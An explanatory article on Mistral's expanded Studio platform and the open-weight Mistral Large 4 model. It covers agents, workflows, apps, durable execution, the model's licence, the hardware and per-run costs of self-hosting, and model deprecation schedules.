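# Mistral Studio and Mistral Large 4: building enterprise agents on an open-weight model

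## What Mistral released and the terms needed to follow it

Mistral is an artificial intelligence company in Paris that trains language models and sells the software and computing power to use them. It published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and has continued to release models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their leading models for download. Mistral also sells Vibe, an assistant for office work and coding; Forge, a service for training and customising models on a company's own data; and Studio, a platform where companies build and run their own AI systems.

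In a post titled *Le Chonk brings the brains. Studio puts it to work*, Mistral presented an expanded Studio together with its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which it nicknamed Le Chonk. K-Pulse 360's *Mistral Studio et Le Chonk accélèrent le déploiement d’agents d’entreprise* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 November 2026. This is consistent with Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes*, a running log of the company's updates, where the post first appeared on 6 November.

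The expansion has two main parts, managed agents and apps. Managed agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps while Studio runs the underlying infrastructure. Apps are web applications that employees use to access these systems, and Studio now provides their hosting, login and access rules. Mistral also announced additions to workflows (processes whose steps follow an order set by a developer in code), to "enterprise context" (the company documents, data and instructions that the AI systems draw on), and to the tools for monitoring and testing the systems.

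Mistral named seven customers and partners that it said already use Studio in production, including the banks ABANCA and BNP Paribas and the shipping group CMA CGM. This seems overstated for at least one of them, the engineering consultancy Alten, which said in the same post that it is training its developers on the platform and described what it will build for its clients.

### Basic terms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. **Inference** means running the trained model. When an employee asks the model to summarize a contract, the contract has to pass through whichever machines are running inference.

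A model has **open weights** when its developer publishes the model's numerical weights for download. A hospital could copy an open-weight model to its own servers and keep using it even if the developer went out of business. With a closed model, the hospital could only send requests to a service run by someone else, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. A developer can release open weights without publishing the training data or making every use free. Mistral's licence for Large 4, for instance, requires companies that sell access to models as a service to get a separate commercial licence.

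By itself, a model only produces output. A **tool call** is a piece of that output in a fixed format, which the surrounding software reads as a request to do something, such as search the error log for the past hour. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model. Because the model never accesses the log directly, a company can put a permission check between the request and its execution.

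An **agent** is a model that makes such calls in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result until the task ends. Mistral's engineers built one in Studio to investigate failures in their live systems. An alert starts the agent, which follows the team's written procedure, asks for approval before sensitive actions, and posts its findings in the team's Slack channel.

An agent needs a link to each system it uses, such as the error log or Slack. **MCP**, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for these links. A company that puts an MCP server in front of its ticket system can let any compatible agent read the tickets, without writing a new integration for each model it tries. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all added MCP support to their APIs within eight days in May 2025. In Studio, a registered link to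 an outside system is called a connector.

Two more terms describe where software runs. A **VPC**, or virtual private cloud, is an isolated network that a customer controls inside a cloud provider. For example, a retailer can rent servers from Amazon and close its section off from other customers. **On-premises** software runs on machines the company keeps itself, such as those in a bank's server room. The platform and the model can run in different places. ABANCA runs Studio in its own cloud environment, while Mistral runs the model. BNP Paribas runs Studio on its own infrastructure.

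### Mistral Large 4

Mistral describes Large 4 as a model with one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The two figures differ because the model is a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks (the experts), each with its own weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small routing component scores the experts, sends the token only to the few that score highest, and combines their outputs.

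About 5% of the model is therefore active for any one token, and each token takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would in an ordinary model of 49 billion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all one trillion parameters have to stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up about a terabyte, so the model is far too large for a single office server, whatever the licence permits.

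The model takes images as well as text. Mistral's *Changelog* lists a context window (the amount of material the model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European datacentres, using data in more than 160 languages. The model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025.

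On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview that let developers use the model through the API but not download it. Over the following weeks, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model for dangerous behaviour, using a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

Mistral published a later version of the model that day. It had undergone three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Test results from early October therefore describe a somewhat different model from the one customers can download. Users can now also set how much the model reasons before it answers to low, medium or high, the default. Mistral promised a full technical report but had not published it when it released the weights.

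### How Studio developed

Much of what Mistral presented in November already existed. The company had opened La Plateforme, its first service for developers, in December 2023. On 27 May 2025 it launched the Agents API, with which a developer could define an agent, give it web search or a library of documents, and let it hand part of a task to another agent. (An earlier interface of the same name dates from July 2024.)

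AI Studio replaced La Plateforme on 24 October 2025. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches its own AI Studio for quick development* described it as a single set of tools for building, evaluating and deploying AI systems, in the cloud or on a customer's own machines. TechBriefly's *Mistral AI launches AI Studio platform for enterprises* (2025) listed its three parts as Observability, for watching how systems behave in use; Agent Runtime, for running long processes that survive failures; and AI Registry, which held the models. At launch, only selected enterprises could join the private beta, and according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI launches rewamped AI Studio for developers*, the functions for observing and evaluating systems were labelled "Coming Soon".

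The missing pieces arrived during 2026, and Mistral's news feed shows the order:

- **27 April:** Workflows entered public preview. Developers write a process in Python, and Studio records each step.
- **By 22 May:** Studio gained connectors, both ready-made and custom, with the option of requiring a person's approval. Further controls over them followed on 24 June.
- **9 July:** Prompts and skills came under version control. A skill is a stored set of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task needs it.
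- **20 August:** Mistral introduced Agentic Search, which helps a system find and check information inside long documents.

Version control lets a company change the prompts in a running application without redeploying it. A developer's code can refer to a prompt by a fixed name, and when the team promotes a new version under that name, the application uses it from then on. The company also keeps a record of which instructions were in force.

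Workflows also supported human approval before November. At the time of the preview, The Decoder's *Mistral AI takes on enterprise AI orchestration with Workflows* reported that a single line of code could pause a workflow until a person agreed, and that early users included the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French employment agency France Travail. Agents could already run inside workflows too, according to *Durable Agents*, a page of Mistral's developer documentation.

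### What was new in November

The clearest additions are the managed agents and the apps. Developers can give a managed agent skills, a sandbox (an isolated environment where it runs code) and subagents that take over parts of the task. They can also attach hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run at set points in the agent's loop. Workflows now have event triggers, which let an event in another business system start a run. Mistral also added a visual graph of each workflow's logic. A new Mistral MCP server lets a developer build all this with an outside coding agent and deploy the result with one command.

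The changes to the rest are harder to identify. Mistral listed enterprise context, observability and evaluations among the areas it was expanding, but its post mostly described what these tools do, without separating new functions from old ones.

The parts also differ in how finished they are. Software companies usually call a product a public preview when anyone may use it but it may still change. General availability means the company supports the product as complete. The table draws on the November announcement and *Studio*, the overview page of Mistral's developer documentation. "No label" means that Mistral uses neither term for the component there.

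| Part of Studio | Before November 2026 | Added in November | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Agents API; agents inside workflows | Managed agents with sandboxes, subagents and hooks | No label |
| Workflows | Processes in Python, with pauses for approval | Event triggers; visual graph | Public preview since April |
| Apps | No equivalent product | Hosting, login, access rules and reusable components | No label; Mistral's cloud only |
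| Enterprise context | Connectors; versioned prompts and skills; Agentic Search | Additions that Mistral did not itemise | No label |
| Observability and evaluations | Part of the AI Studio plan since October 2025 | Additions that Mistral did not itemise | No label; Enterprise-tier customers only |

Mistral labeled Workflows a preview in the component's documentation, where it told developers that it planned no major changes but might still make some. Mistral did not say in its November post that the preview had ended, so a company about to run cargo releases or customer checks on the system could still face major changes.

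Mistral's agent tools have changed the most. When the Agents API was about a year and a half old, Mistral moved its guides to the deprecated section of the documentation. It also plans to deprecate the agents inside workflows. Mistral directs new projects to the Agents SDK, a Python package, and provides a page for existing customers explaining what does not carry over.

### The promise of control

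Mistral advertises the combination of Studio and Large 4 as giving customers "full control over your models, data and infrastructure". Its French news page, *Le Chonk apporte l'intelligence. Studio la met au travail*, promises control without calling it "full". In the body of the announcement, Mistral extends the claim to agents' behaviour, saying that customers decide which tools an agent may reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. The promise combines different kinds of control, and in practice a customer can have one without the others.

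One is control of the model, meaning whether a customer can inspect it, change it and keep a given version running for as long as it likes. For example, developers could switch off the preview model's reasoning until 28 October, when Mistral removed that setting from the API and requests that still used it began to return an error. A customer running its own copy of a model decides when to make such a change, but running a copy requires the weights, a licence that covers the customer's business, and enough hardware.

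Who controls the data and the machines is a separate question. The bank ABANCA, for example, hosts the platform in its own cloud, but each request to the model goes to Mistral for inference. Mistral also invites customers to deploy Studio's agents, workflows and apps wherever they like, but according to its documentation, apps run only on Mistral's cloud.

Owning the hardware a model runs on gives a company very little control over what its agents do. A bank could run Large 4 in its own server room and still give an agent unrestricted access to its payment system. Another bank could leave everything on Mistral's cloud and require an employee to approve each transfer. The second bank would have much more control over what happens to its customers' money, though far less over its model and data.

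## Agents, workflows and apps: three ways to automate a process

Mistral tells developers to choose what to build in Studio based on whether a model, a developer's code or an employee decides the next step. It recommends an agent when the next step depends on the result of the previous one, as in an investigation across monitoring tools, code and support tickets. It recommends a workflow when business rules fix the steps, as in sorting support requests and sending each to the right team, and an app when people have to review results, give feedback or approve an action. A developer who only wants a single answer from a model can call the model directly.

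Agents and workflows are alternatives because, at any given point, either the model or the code determines the next step. An app is more of an interface to an agent or a workflow, which does the work.

Approvals don't always require an app, either. Mistral AI's *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026), published when Workflows launched in April, explained that a reviewer could answer a paused workflow from the company's chat assistant or another connected program. Managed agents can ask for approval too, so a process that needs one yes or no from a manager can do without an app. If twenty accountants have to compare documents, correct figures and send cases back, an app is probably worth building.

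### How an agent works through a task

In the Agents SDK, an agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the program that calls the model, runs the tools it picks and records each step. The developer defines the agent in Python by naming a model and usually adding instructions and tools. A tool can be an ordinary Python function, such as a bank account lookup. The developer also decides what the model receives when a function fails, so that the model can try another approach. Connectors and MCP servers supply more tools.

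Skills keep the agent's instructions short. A bank could store a ten-page procedure for payments to sanctioned countries as a skill, so that the agent reads it only in the few cases that need it.

A session records everything the agent does, with one entry for each message, tool call and result. Within a session, a turn runs from an incoming message to the agent's answer. Mistral AI's *Managed Agents* illustrates a turn with an agent that reviews suspicious payments. A bank customer tries to send €9,800 to a new beneficiary in the United Arab Emirates. The amount is 8.5 times his largest payment in the past year. The bank's monitoring system flags the transfer and sends an alert to the agent, which opens a session.

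The harness sends the alert message to the model, and the model returns a tool call to read the full alert. The harness runs the tool and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The same exchange repeats for the account history, the customer's identity file, the sanctions lists and news about the recipient. The model then calls the tool that opens a case. Because the bank requires approval for that tool, the turn pauses until an analyst agrees. The harness opens the case, the model writes its review, and the turn ends.

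A workflow could also have read those five sources, since a developer could list them in advance. In April, Mistral presented a workflow for a similar job, checking new customers against sanctions lists and other records. An agent is the better choice when one result changes what to read next. If the recipient's name nearly matches a name on a sanctions list, an agent with the right tools can look up who owns the recipient's company. A workflow will do that only if a developer anticipated the case.

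When a turn ends, the SDK returns either a "Completed" result with the answer or a "Failed" result with an error, such as a wrong API key. A program that checks on a turn may also get a "Blocked" result, which lists the approvals still pending. "Completed" means only that the model gave an answer, which could be incorrect, as when a review clears a money launderer.

People can interrupt an agent's turn or send another message, which joins the turn already under way, and developers can limit the number of steps in a turn. For agents deployed with Studio, an approval request waits for one hour by default. A session ends after 24 hours, or after four hours if nothing happens or the agent is only waiting for a person. A bank would have to raise these limits to keep a request from Friday evening open until its analysts return on Monday.

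For larger jobs, an agent can hand parts of the work to subagents, which work in parallel and report back to it. A subagent can have its own tools and start more subagents. Mistral AI publishes sample programs with much larger groups. In one, 300 agents each take one open issue in a software project and coordinate through a message board. In another, 60 agents test a program and check one another's bug reports.

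All of this may still change. The documentation for managed agents, unlike the Studio overview, labels them a public preview and warns that updates may require customers to change their code. Even in Mistral's introductory examples, two short programs that greet a user import the SDK and read the agent's answer in different ways.

### Moving from the Agents API

Companies that built on the Agents API have to make a larger change. The agent's loop is the same in the new SDK. The main difference is how much of the work around it Mistral now does for the developer.

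In the old interface, described in Mistral AI's *Agents & Conversations*, a developer first created an agent on Mistral's servers and received its ID, then started a conversation with it in a separate request. Mistral ran built-in tools such as web search, but when the model called one of the developer's own functions, the developer's program had to run it and send back the result. If the program crashed halfway through a long task, the developer had to work out where to resume.

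This is probably the main reason for the replacement. Mistral now says an agent in production needs recovery from crashes, machines to run on, safe storage for passwords, and a record of every step. The SDK and Studio provide these together, and the same agent code can run on a developer's laptop, the company's servers or Mistral's cloud.

| In the Agents API | Closest counterpart in the Agents SDK |
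|---|---|
| An agent stored on Mistral's servers, which programs call by its ID | An agent defined in the company's own Python code |
| A conversation, which gets a new ID with each added message | A session, which groups its entries into turns |
| The company's program runs its own functions and returns the results | The harness runs the functions |
| Handoffs, in which one agent passes a task to another | Subagents, which report back to the agent that started them |

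Existing customers therefore have to rewrite the code that creates agents, continues conversations and answers tool calls. Systems with handoffs may need a new design, because the agent in charge now has to combine its subagents' reports. Mistral's migration guide explains the move one concept at a time. Programming language may be another obstacle, because the SDK requires Python 3.12, 3.13 or 3.14, whereas a program in any language could send web requests to the old API.

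Mistral is also discontinuing durable agents, which run inside workflows. In the mode that Mistral recommended for production, these agents depended on the Agents API, so they could hardly have continued without it. Unless the developer supplied an existing agent's ID, each run could also create a new agent on Mistral's servers, and the software never deleted it.

### How a workflow survives a crash

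A workflow has two kinds of code. The workflow code sets the order of steps, and activities carry out the steps, such as reading a file, querying a database or calling a model. Both run on workers, which are processes that hold the company's code. A separate program, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the workers and records each run in an event history.

Mistral built this on Temporal, an open-source engine that, according to Mistral, also coordinates processes at Netflix, Stripe and Salesforce. Mistral added functions that AI systems need, such as streaming a model's output as it appears. The technique, called durable execution, relies on replaying the event history.

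Suppose a workflow reads an invoice, looks up the matching order, compares the two and books a payment. The worker crashes after the order lookup, so another worker takes over and runs the workflow code again from the first line. For the invoice reading and the order lookup, the platform returns the results from the event history instead of repeating the activities. The code reaches the comparison with the same information as before the crash and continues normally.

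Replay succeeds only if the code is deterministic. Temporal's *Workflow Determinism* defines this as producing the same commands in the same order when given the same history.

A workflow can break this rule just by reading the clock. For example, it might send invoices that arrive before noon to one team and later ones to another. The first run checks the time at 11:58 and chooses the morning team. After a crash, the code runs again at 12:05 and chooses the afternoon team, which doesn't match the event history, so the workflow fails. The SDK therefore provides its own functions for the time, random numbers and unique identifiers, which return the same values during replay.

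By default, the SDK also raises an error as soon as workflow code calls a function known to be unsafe. Developers can turn this protection off, but Mistral AI's *Workflows* strongly advises against it. With the protection off, an unsafe call would silently damage the history, and the error might surface only at the next restart, hours or days later.

A model call creates the same problem as reading the clock. A model asked why an invoice differs from an order may answer "duplicate charge" the first time and "wrong price" the second. If the workflow code made the call directly, a replay could take a different branch from the original run. Developers therefore put model calls in activities. Once the activity succeeds, the platform stores the answer and returns it in every replay.

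Mistral calls workflows "deterministic code", meaning that one run can be reconstructed from its history. The term could mislead a business manager, because the model may give different answers in two separate runs with the same invoice, and the invoice may end up in different places.

A workflow can also pause until another program sends it a message, called a signal, for example when a manager clicks "approve". The workflow stays suspended and uses no computing power until the signal arrives or a time limit expires, as Mistral AI's *Waiting for Conditions* explains. One of Mistral's customers uses such a pause when releasing cargo. The workflow checks shipping documents against customs rules, flags anything that needs a person's signature, waits for approval and then releases the goods.

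Mistral advertises workflows that run for months, but the default limit for a whole run is one hour, including waiting time. Unless the developer raises that limit, a workflow waiting overnight for a signature will time out. A workflow's event history is also limited to 51,200 events or 50 megabytes, so a very long process has to carry the information it still needs into a new history before reaching either limit.

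### What retries can and cannot repair

Most failures are less severe than a crash. For example, a server responds too slowly, or a connection drops for a second. If an activity fails in this way, the platform retries it, up to a limit the developer sets.

Retries make a large difference to long processes. Suppose a process has 20 steps and each fails 2% of the time. Without retries, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If each step gets up to three attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.02³, or eight in a million, and all 20 steps succeed in about 99.98% of runs.

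The calculation assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. In practice, failures often share a cause. If a supplier's server is down for ten minutes, three attempts within a few seconds will all fail. Developers can lengthen the pauses between attempts. In an example in Mistral AI's *Activity basics*, the delay doubles each time, from one second to two, four and eight. Five attempts would then include 15 seconds of waiting, enough to outlast a brief network fault but not a ten-minute outage. When the attempts run out, the failure passes to the workflow code, which a developer can write to alert someone.

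Retries can also cause damage. Suppose an activity sends €5,000 to a supplier, and the worker crashes before it reports success. The platform has no record that the payment went through, so it runs the activity again and may pay the supplier twice. Mistral AI's *Activities* therefore tells developers to write activities that are safe to repeat. A common method is to give each payment a unique number, so the bank can recognise and reject a duplicate. The workflow must create the number before the activity starts, so that every attempt uses the same one.

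It also helps to keep activities small. If one activity looks up an order, calls the model and updates the accounts, a failure in the update makes the platform repeat all three steps. With three separate activities, it repeats only the update.

None of this corrects a model's judgement. The platform retries an activity only if it raises an error or times out. If a model reads €1,400 as €14,000, the activity still completes, so the platform stores the wrong figure as a success and returns it in every replay. If a process depended on 20 independent judgements, each correct 98% of the time, about a third of runs would contain at least one mistake, however many retries the developer allowed.

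Developers can turn some of these mistakes into errors. An activity can check whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total and, if they don't, raise an error so that the platform asks the model again. A hook can check an agent's final answer and make the agent correct it. These checks only catch mistakes that a program can recognise, so they would miss a model blaming the wrong company for a late delivery.

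Mistral acknowledged in April that automated routing of customer support tickets "will get things wrong". Its solution was to let the support team see why a ticket went to the wrong place and correct the workflow without retraining the model. Developers can also reset a run to an earlier point and continue from there, but a reset can't undo an email or payment that has already gone out.

### A disputed invoice

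A dispute over an invoice can involve an agent, a workflow and an app. For example, a manufacturer might agree to pay a haulage firm €11,000 for a delivery and then receive an invoice for €12,400.

1. The invoice arrives by email, which starts a workflow. One activity uses a model to extract the supplier, order number and amount, and another looks up the order.
2. The workflow code compares the amounts. If they matched, it would go straight to payment. Because they differ by €1,400, it starts an agent.
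3. The agent reads the contract and finds that the haulage firm may charge €200 for each hour its lorry waits at the factory. The invoice lists seven hours. The agent checks the gate records, which show four, and recommends paying €11,800.
4. The workflow pauses. An accountant opens an app that shows the recommendation next to the contract and the gate records, and approves the lower amount.
5. The app sends the decision to the workflow as a signal. The workflow pays the supplier and sends an explanation.

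The manufacturer could give the whole job to one agent and require approval for payments. The model would then decide whether to compare the invoice with the order, and it might occasionally skip this check, which workflow code would always run. If the manufacturer used a workflow without an agent, its developers would need to write a separate branch for every cause of a dispute, such as waiting time, damaged goods or exchange rates, and a person would still have to handle any unfamiliar case.

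The app is the easiest of the three to leave out. Mistral lets employees use agents and workflows through Vibe before anyone builds an app, so a small accounts department could start with Vibe. It might want an app later, when the accountants need to see the evidence side by side or when each person has a different approval limit.

### A workflow made entirely of agents

The boundary is less obvious when agents carry out every step of a workflow. Suppose one agent investigates the dispute, a second writes to the haulage firm, and a third checks the letter against the contract before it goes out. By Mistral's test, the process as a whole is still a workflow, because code fixes the order of the steps and the agents can't skip the check. But within each step, the model decides what to read and do.

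The manufacturer can thus be sure that the check takes place, but the check may still be wrong. If all three agents use the same model, the third may misread the same clause that the first did. A person or a check written in ordinary code would be less likely to repeat that mistake.

Durable agents are harder to classify. In one of Mistral's examples, a finance workflow does little more than start an agent, pass it a question about interest rates and return the answer. Studio runs and records this as a workflow, but the model makes all the important choices, so for the purposes of supervision it is an agent.

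Putting an agent inside a workflow also complicates recovery. If a developer runs the whole agent as a single activity, a failure after 50 minutes sends it back to the beginning, and it may repeat actions. Durable agents could avoid this by making each tool a separate activity. A managed agent deployed with Studio resumes from its last finished model call or tool call. Developers therefore no longer need to choose a workflow just because a task has to survive a crash, and can decide based on whether the order of steps should be fixed.

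### Building and deploying with a coding agent

Developers can use a coding agent, such as Mistral's Vibe, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to write and edit the code for these systems. With the Mistral CLI, a set of typed commands, the agent can sign in to Studio, create the basic files for an app or workflow and run the result on the developer's machine. The Mistral MCP server gives the agent tools to access the company's Studio workspace, which holds a team's projects. Any program that supports MCP can connect to the server with a Studio API key, so a team that already uses Claude Code does not have to switch to Vibe.

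In the invoice example, a developer could describe the process to the coding agent, let it write the workflow and then test the workflow with old invoices. If the workflow reads the ordinary clock, the SDK raises an error immediately and the test fails, so the coding agent can correct the code before any new invoices arrive.

Mistral advertises deployment with a single command, which is `mistral deploy` for an app and `agents deploy` for an agent on Mistral's cloud. The command builds the system from code already saved to a shared repository, which must be on GitHub for agents. Passwords for the customer's other systems must also be in place. For workflows, developers following Mistral's introductory guide push the project to GitHub, and Mistral builds and runs the worker from there. To run an agent on its own servers, a company uses `agents serve` instead.

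People who do not program can also contribute. An accounts manager can describe the invoice process to Vibe in ordinary language and get a first version of the workflow, which developers then refine.

In April, Mistral wrote that Workflows could take an organisation from identifying a use case to production "in days". The shipping company CMA CGM, which runs cargo and customer service processes on Studio, said in the November announcement that each new process takes "weeks rather than months". CMA CGM's figure is probably more realistic for a large business, because a coding agent can shorten the programming, but someone still has to decide which differences the company will dispute and who may approve a payment.

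## Control over the model: open weights, licence and self-hosting

A customer's control over the model behind a Studio agent depends mostly on what the developer has released. The developer of a hosted model can raise its price, change it or withdraw it, but a customer with open weights can keep a copy. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training code and data, under terms that let anyone use, study and change them for any purpose.

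During its preview, Large 4 was available only as a hosted model. On 9 October, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that Mistral was already calling the model open-weight while its documentation read "Coming soon" under both weights and licence. The weights and licence appeared at the end of that month on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Mistral released Large 4's weights and a compressed version of them, but the model is still not open source. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, attributed this to the licence, which requires some companies to get Mistral's permission to use the model. Training data is the other obstacle. *Mistral Large 3*, the European Open Source AI Index's entry for the model's predecessor, shows no information on the data used at any stage of training. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index, accused Mistral of "open-washing"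 and argued that nobody can properly evaluate a model or test its legal compliance without documented data.

A bank can evaluate a model without knowing what it was trained on, for example by running it on last year's payment alerts and counting the mistakes. But the bank can't find out whether the training data included public benchmark questions or personal data, so it has to trust Mistral on both.

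### What the licence allows

Mistral adapted its Ecosystem Open-Weight License from the permissive MIT software licence. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI site, anyone may use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise. People who redistribute it only have to include the licence notice.

The licence's second paragraph contains the exception. A company that has a "Model as a Service" business, or an affiliate with one, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers giving outsiders access to the model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs, parameters or training data. It doesn't cover products that have the model built into particular functions, or services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs.

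| Plan | Separate licence from Mistral? |
|---|---|
| A bank runs Large 4 on its own servers to review payments | No |
| A software company sells an invoice checker that uses Large 4 to read each invoice | No |
| A software company sells an assistant to which customers can give any instruction | Unclear |
| A cloud provider sells access to Large 4 through an API | Yes |

The assistant is hard to classify because the licence doesn't define how much control over the inputs counts as "meaningful". KIberblick advises companies planning such products to ask Mistral before they build them.

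Affiliates could also be a problem. If a telecoms group has a small cloud subsidiary that rents out open models, and the exception applies to the whole group, the group may need a licence even to use Large 4 in its own call centres. KIberblick also describes internal use as free but doesn't discuss such a group, so the group's lawyers would have to settle the question with Mistral.

Large 3 had no such exception. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone sell access to the model. When Mistral announced it in December 2025, customers could already get it from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Together AI, Fireworks and others.

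This difference affects even companies that will never sell access to the model. A hospital without suitable hardware can pay any host to run Large 3 and switch to another if the price rises. For Large 4, it can choose only among hosts that have an agreement with Mistral. The licence appears to allow the hospital to rent bare servers and run Large 4 itself, but it would then need staff who know how to do so.

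For large companies that run their own models, Large 4's terms are better than some of Mistral's earlier ones. Mistral released Large 2 in 2024 under a research licence and sold commercial licences separately. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) barred any business with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which would exclude a bank the size of BNP Paribas. Large 4's terms set no revenue limit.

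Small hosting companies would do better with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot requires a separate agreement only when a group's revenue reaches $20 million, though it also wants very large products to display the model's name.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into a server

Mistral's main version of Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, by Mistral's count, and stores each one in 8 bits, using a format called FP8. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the size of the files on Hugging Face as 1.06 terabytes. A company hosting the model itself needs enough GPU memory to hold them.

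Mistral's compressed version uses NVFP4, a format for recent Nvidia chips. It stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. The weights take up 610 gigabytes. They would take up about 590 if Mistral had compressed everything this way, but it compressed only the experts and left the other layers in FP8. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists for this version.

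The server also needs space for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed. Without the cache, the server would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations running at once.

Digital Matters collected the table's memory sizes and tested setups from chipmakers and from the guides for vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

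| Server with eight GPUs | Total memory | Left after loading FP8 weights | Setup in the vLLM guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | FP8 on two servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | NVFP4 on one server |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | FP8 on one server |
| AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | 1,240 GB | FP8 on one server |

A server with eight H200s can hold Large 4's FP8 weights, but each GPU would have less than 9 gigabytes left for everything else. Mistral lists a single H200 server as enough for Large 3 in FP8, so companies that bought one for that model would have to buy a second to run Large 4.

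The compressed version needs less memory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that it runs on four B200s or B300s. Four B200s have 720 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 110 for the cache after loading the weights. Other developers have compressed the model to as little as 233 gigabytes, using roughly one bit per parameter for much of it, but compression that heavy usually makes a model's answers worse.

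### The price of one agent run

A company that doesn't want to run servers can pay by the token. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Cached input, which its servers have recently processed, costs $0.07 per million tokens.

The cache discount matters for agents because the harness sends the conversation so far with every model call. The agent from the previous section that reviews suspicious payments calls the model seven times, six times to choose a tool and once to write its review. Suppose the first request contains 8,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and alert text. The model writes 1,000 tokens in each call, including its reasoning, and each tool returns 4,000. Each request is therefore 5,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the last is 38,000 tokens long.

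| Type of token | Number in the run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 38,000 | $0.70 | 2.66 cents |
| Cached input | 123,000 | $0.07 | 0.86 cents |
| Output | 7,000 | $2.10 | 1.47 cents |
| Total | 168,000 | | 4.99 cents |

The review costs about five cents. If none of the repeated text came from the cache, it would cost 13 cents.

These token counts are assumptions, and harder jobs cost far more. KIberblick reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis paid an average of $2.06 per task to run Large 4 on its general index, about 40 times the price of the payment review.

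### When a rented server becomes cheaper

Digital Matters calculated that a rented server with eight GPUs would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens per second, day and night, to match the price of Mistral's API. At $2.10 per million tokens, this implies a rent of about $128 an hour, or $3,100 a day.

For $3,100, a bank could buy about 62,000 of the five-cent payment reviews through the API. If its tasks cost as much as those of Artificial Analysis, it would break even at about 1,500 tasks a day.

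The figure of 17,000 tokens per second is too high for most agents because it leaves out what API customers pay for input. In the payment review, input makes up 70% of the bill. At 62,000 reviews a day, the server would have to generate only about 5,000 tokens per second, though it would also have to process 27,000 tokens of new input per second.

A server with six of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs might keep up, judging by a test of a DeepSeek model that vLLM (2026) published. Each GPU read 22,476 tokens per second, or handled 3,072 under a mixed load in which the model read two tokens for each one it wrote. If the mixed figure counts reading and writing together, which is the cautious assumption, each GPU writes about 1,000 tokens per second. Five GPUs could then write the 5,000 tokens and read 10,000 tokens of input, and a sixth could read the other 17,000.

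That leaves two GPUs spare, but Large 4 would probably use them up, because the DeepSeek model is smaller (its compressed weights fit on two GPUs) and the test conversations were much shorter than the bank's. One server with this kind of chip could perhaps just manage 62,000 reviews if they arrived evenly over 24 hours.

Payments don't arrive that evenly. If the bank's alerts all came within eight working hours, the load per second would triple, and the bank would need about three servers, which would sit idle at night. The rent would triple, while the API bill would stay the same. A bank that can't tolerate an outage also needs a spare server, and somebody has to maintain the machines.

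Other changes favour self-hosting. Running the compressed model on four GPUs should cut the rental cost by about half, though it would also handle less traffic. Mistral's prices could also rise. During the preview, Mistral listed Large 4 at $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output, with a 50% discount. At the full list prices, the break-even point would be about 31,000 reviews a day. Being able to run the model itself limits how much a price rise can hurt a company, even if it never rents a server.

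Digital Matters concluded that self-hosting makes sense for data that can't leave a company's systems, but that most organisations shouldn't do it to save money. The arithmetic supports the second conclusion for nearly any company whose work follows office hours. Self-hosting is most likely to save money for businesses with heavy traffic around the clock, such as an airline whose agents answer passengers in every time zone.

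### Keeping a model that Mistral withdraws

Mistral best delivers on its promise of control over the model when a company wants to keep a particular version. According to its page for Large 3, Mistral deprecated that model on 31 October 2026, two days after releasing the weights of Large 4. A deprecated model still works on the API, but new projects should use its replacement. Mistral will eventually retire the old model, after which requests to it will fail.

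The notice Mistral gives before removing a model from its API varies. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a tracker of changes to AI services, shows 24 days for some older small models and more than six months for one from 2023. The models Mistral deprecated between February and May 2026 each got about three months. If Large 3 gets the same, it will leave the API around the end of January 2027. ChangeRadar still listed it as active on 25 November, but Mistral's own page is more reliable.

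API customers then have to move to Large 4, which costs 40% more per token than Large 3 at the prices Mistral announced for Large 3 in December 2025. Testing may well cost them more than the tokens. A bank that checked its payment agent against 500 old cases using Large 3 has to run them again, because Large 4 may clear a transfer that Large 3 flagged, or flag hundreds of harmless ones. The bank may also have to rewrite its instructions, and Mistral sets the schedule for all of this work.

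A bank that downloaded Large 3 is unaffected, and its copy gives the same quality of answers in February as in October. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* still provides the command for running the model on eight H200s. Mistral likewise retired Large 2 from the API in March 2025, eight months after its release, but still lists its weights.

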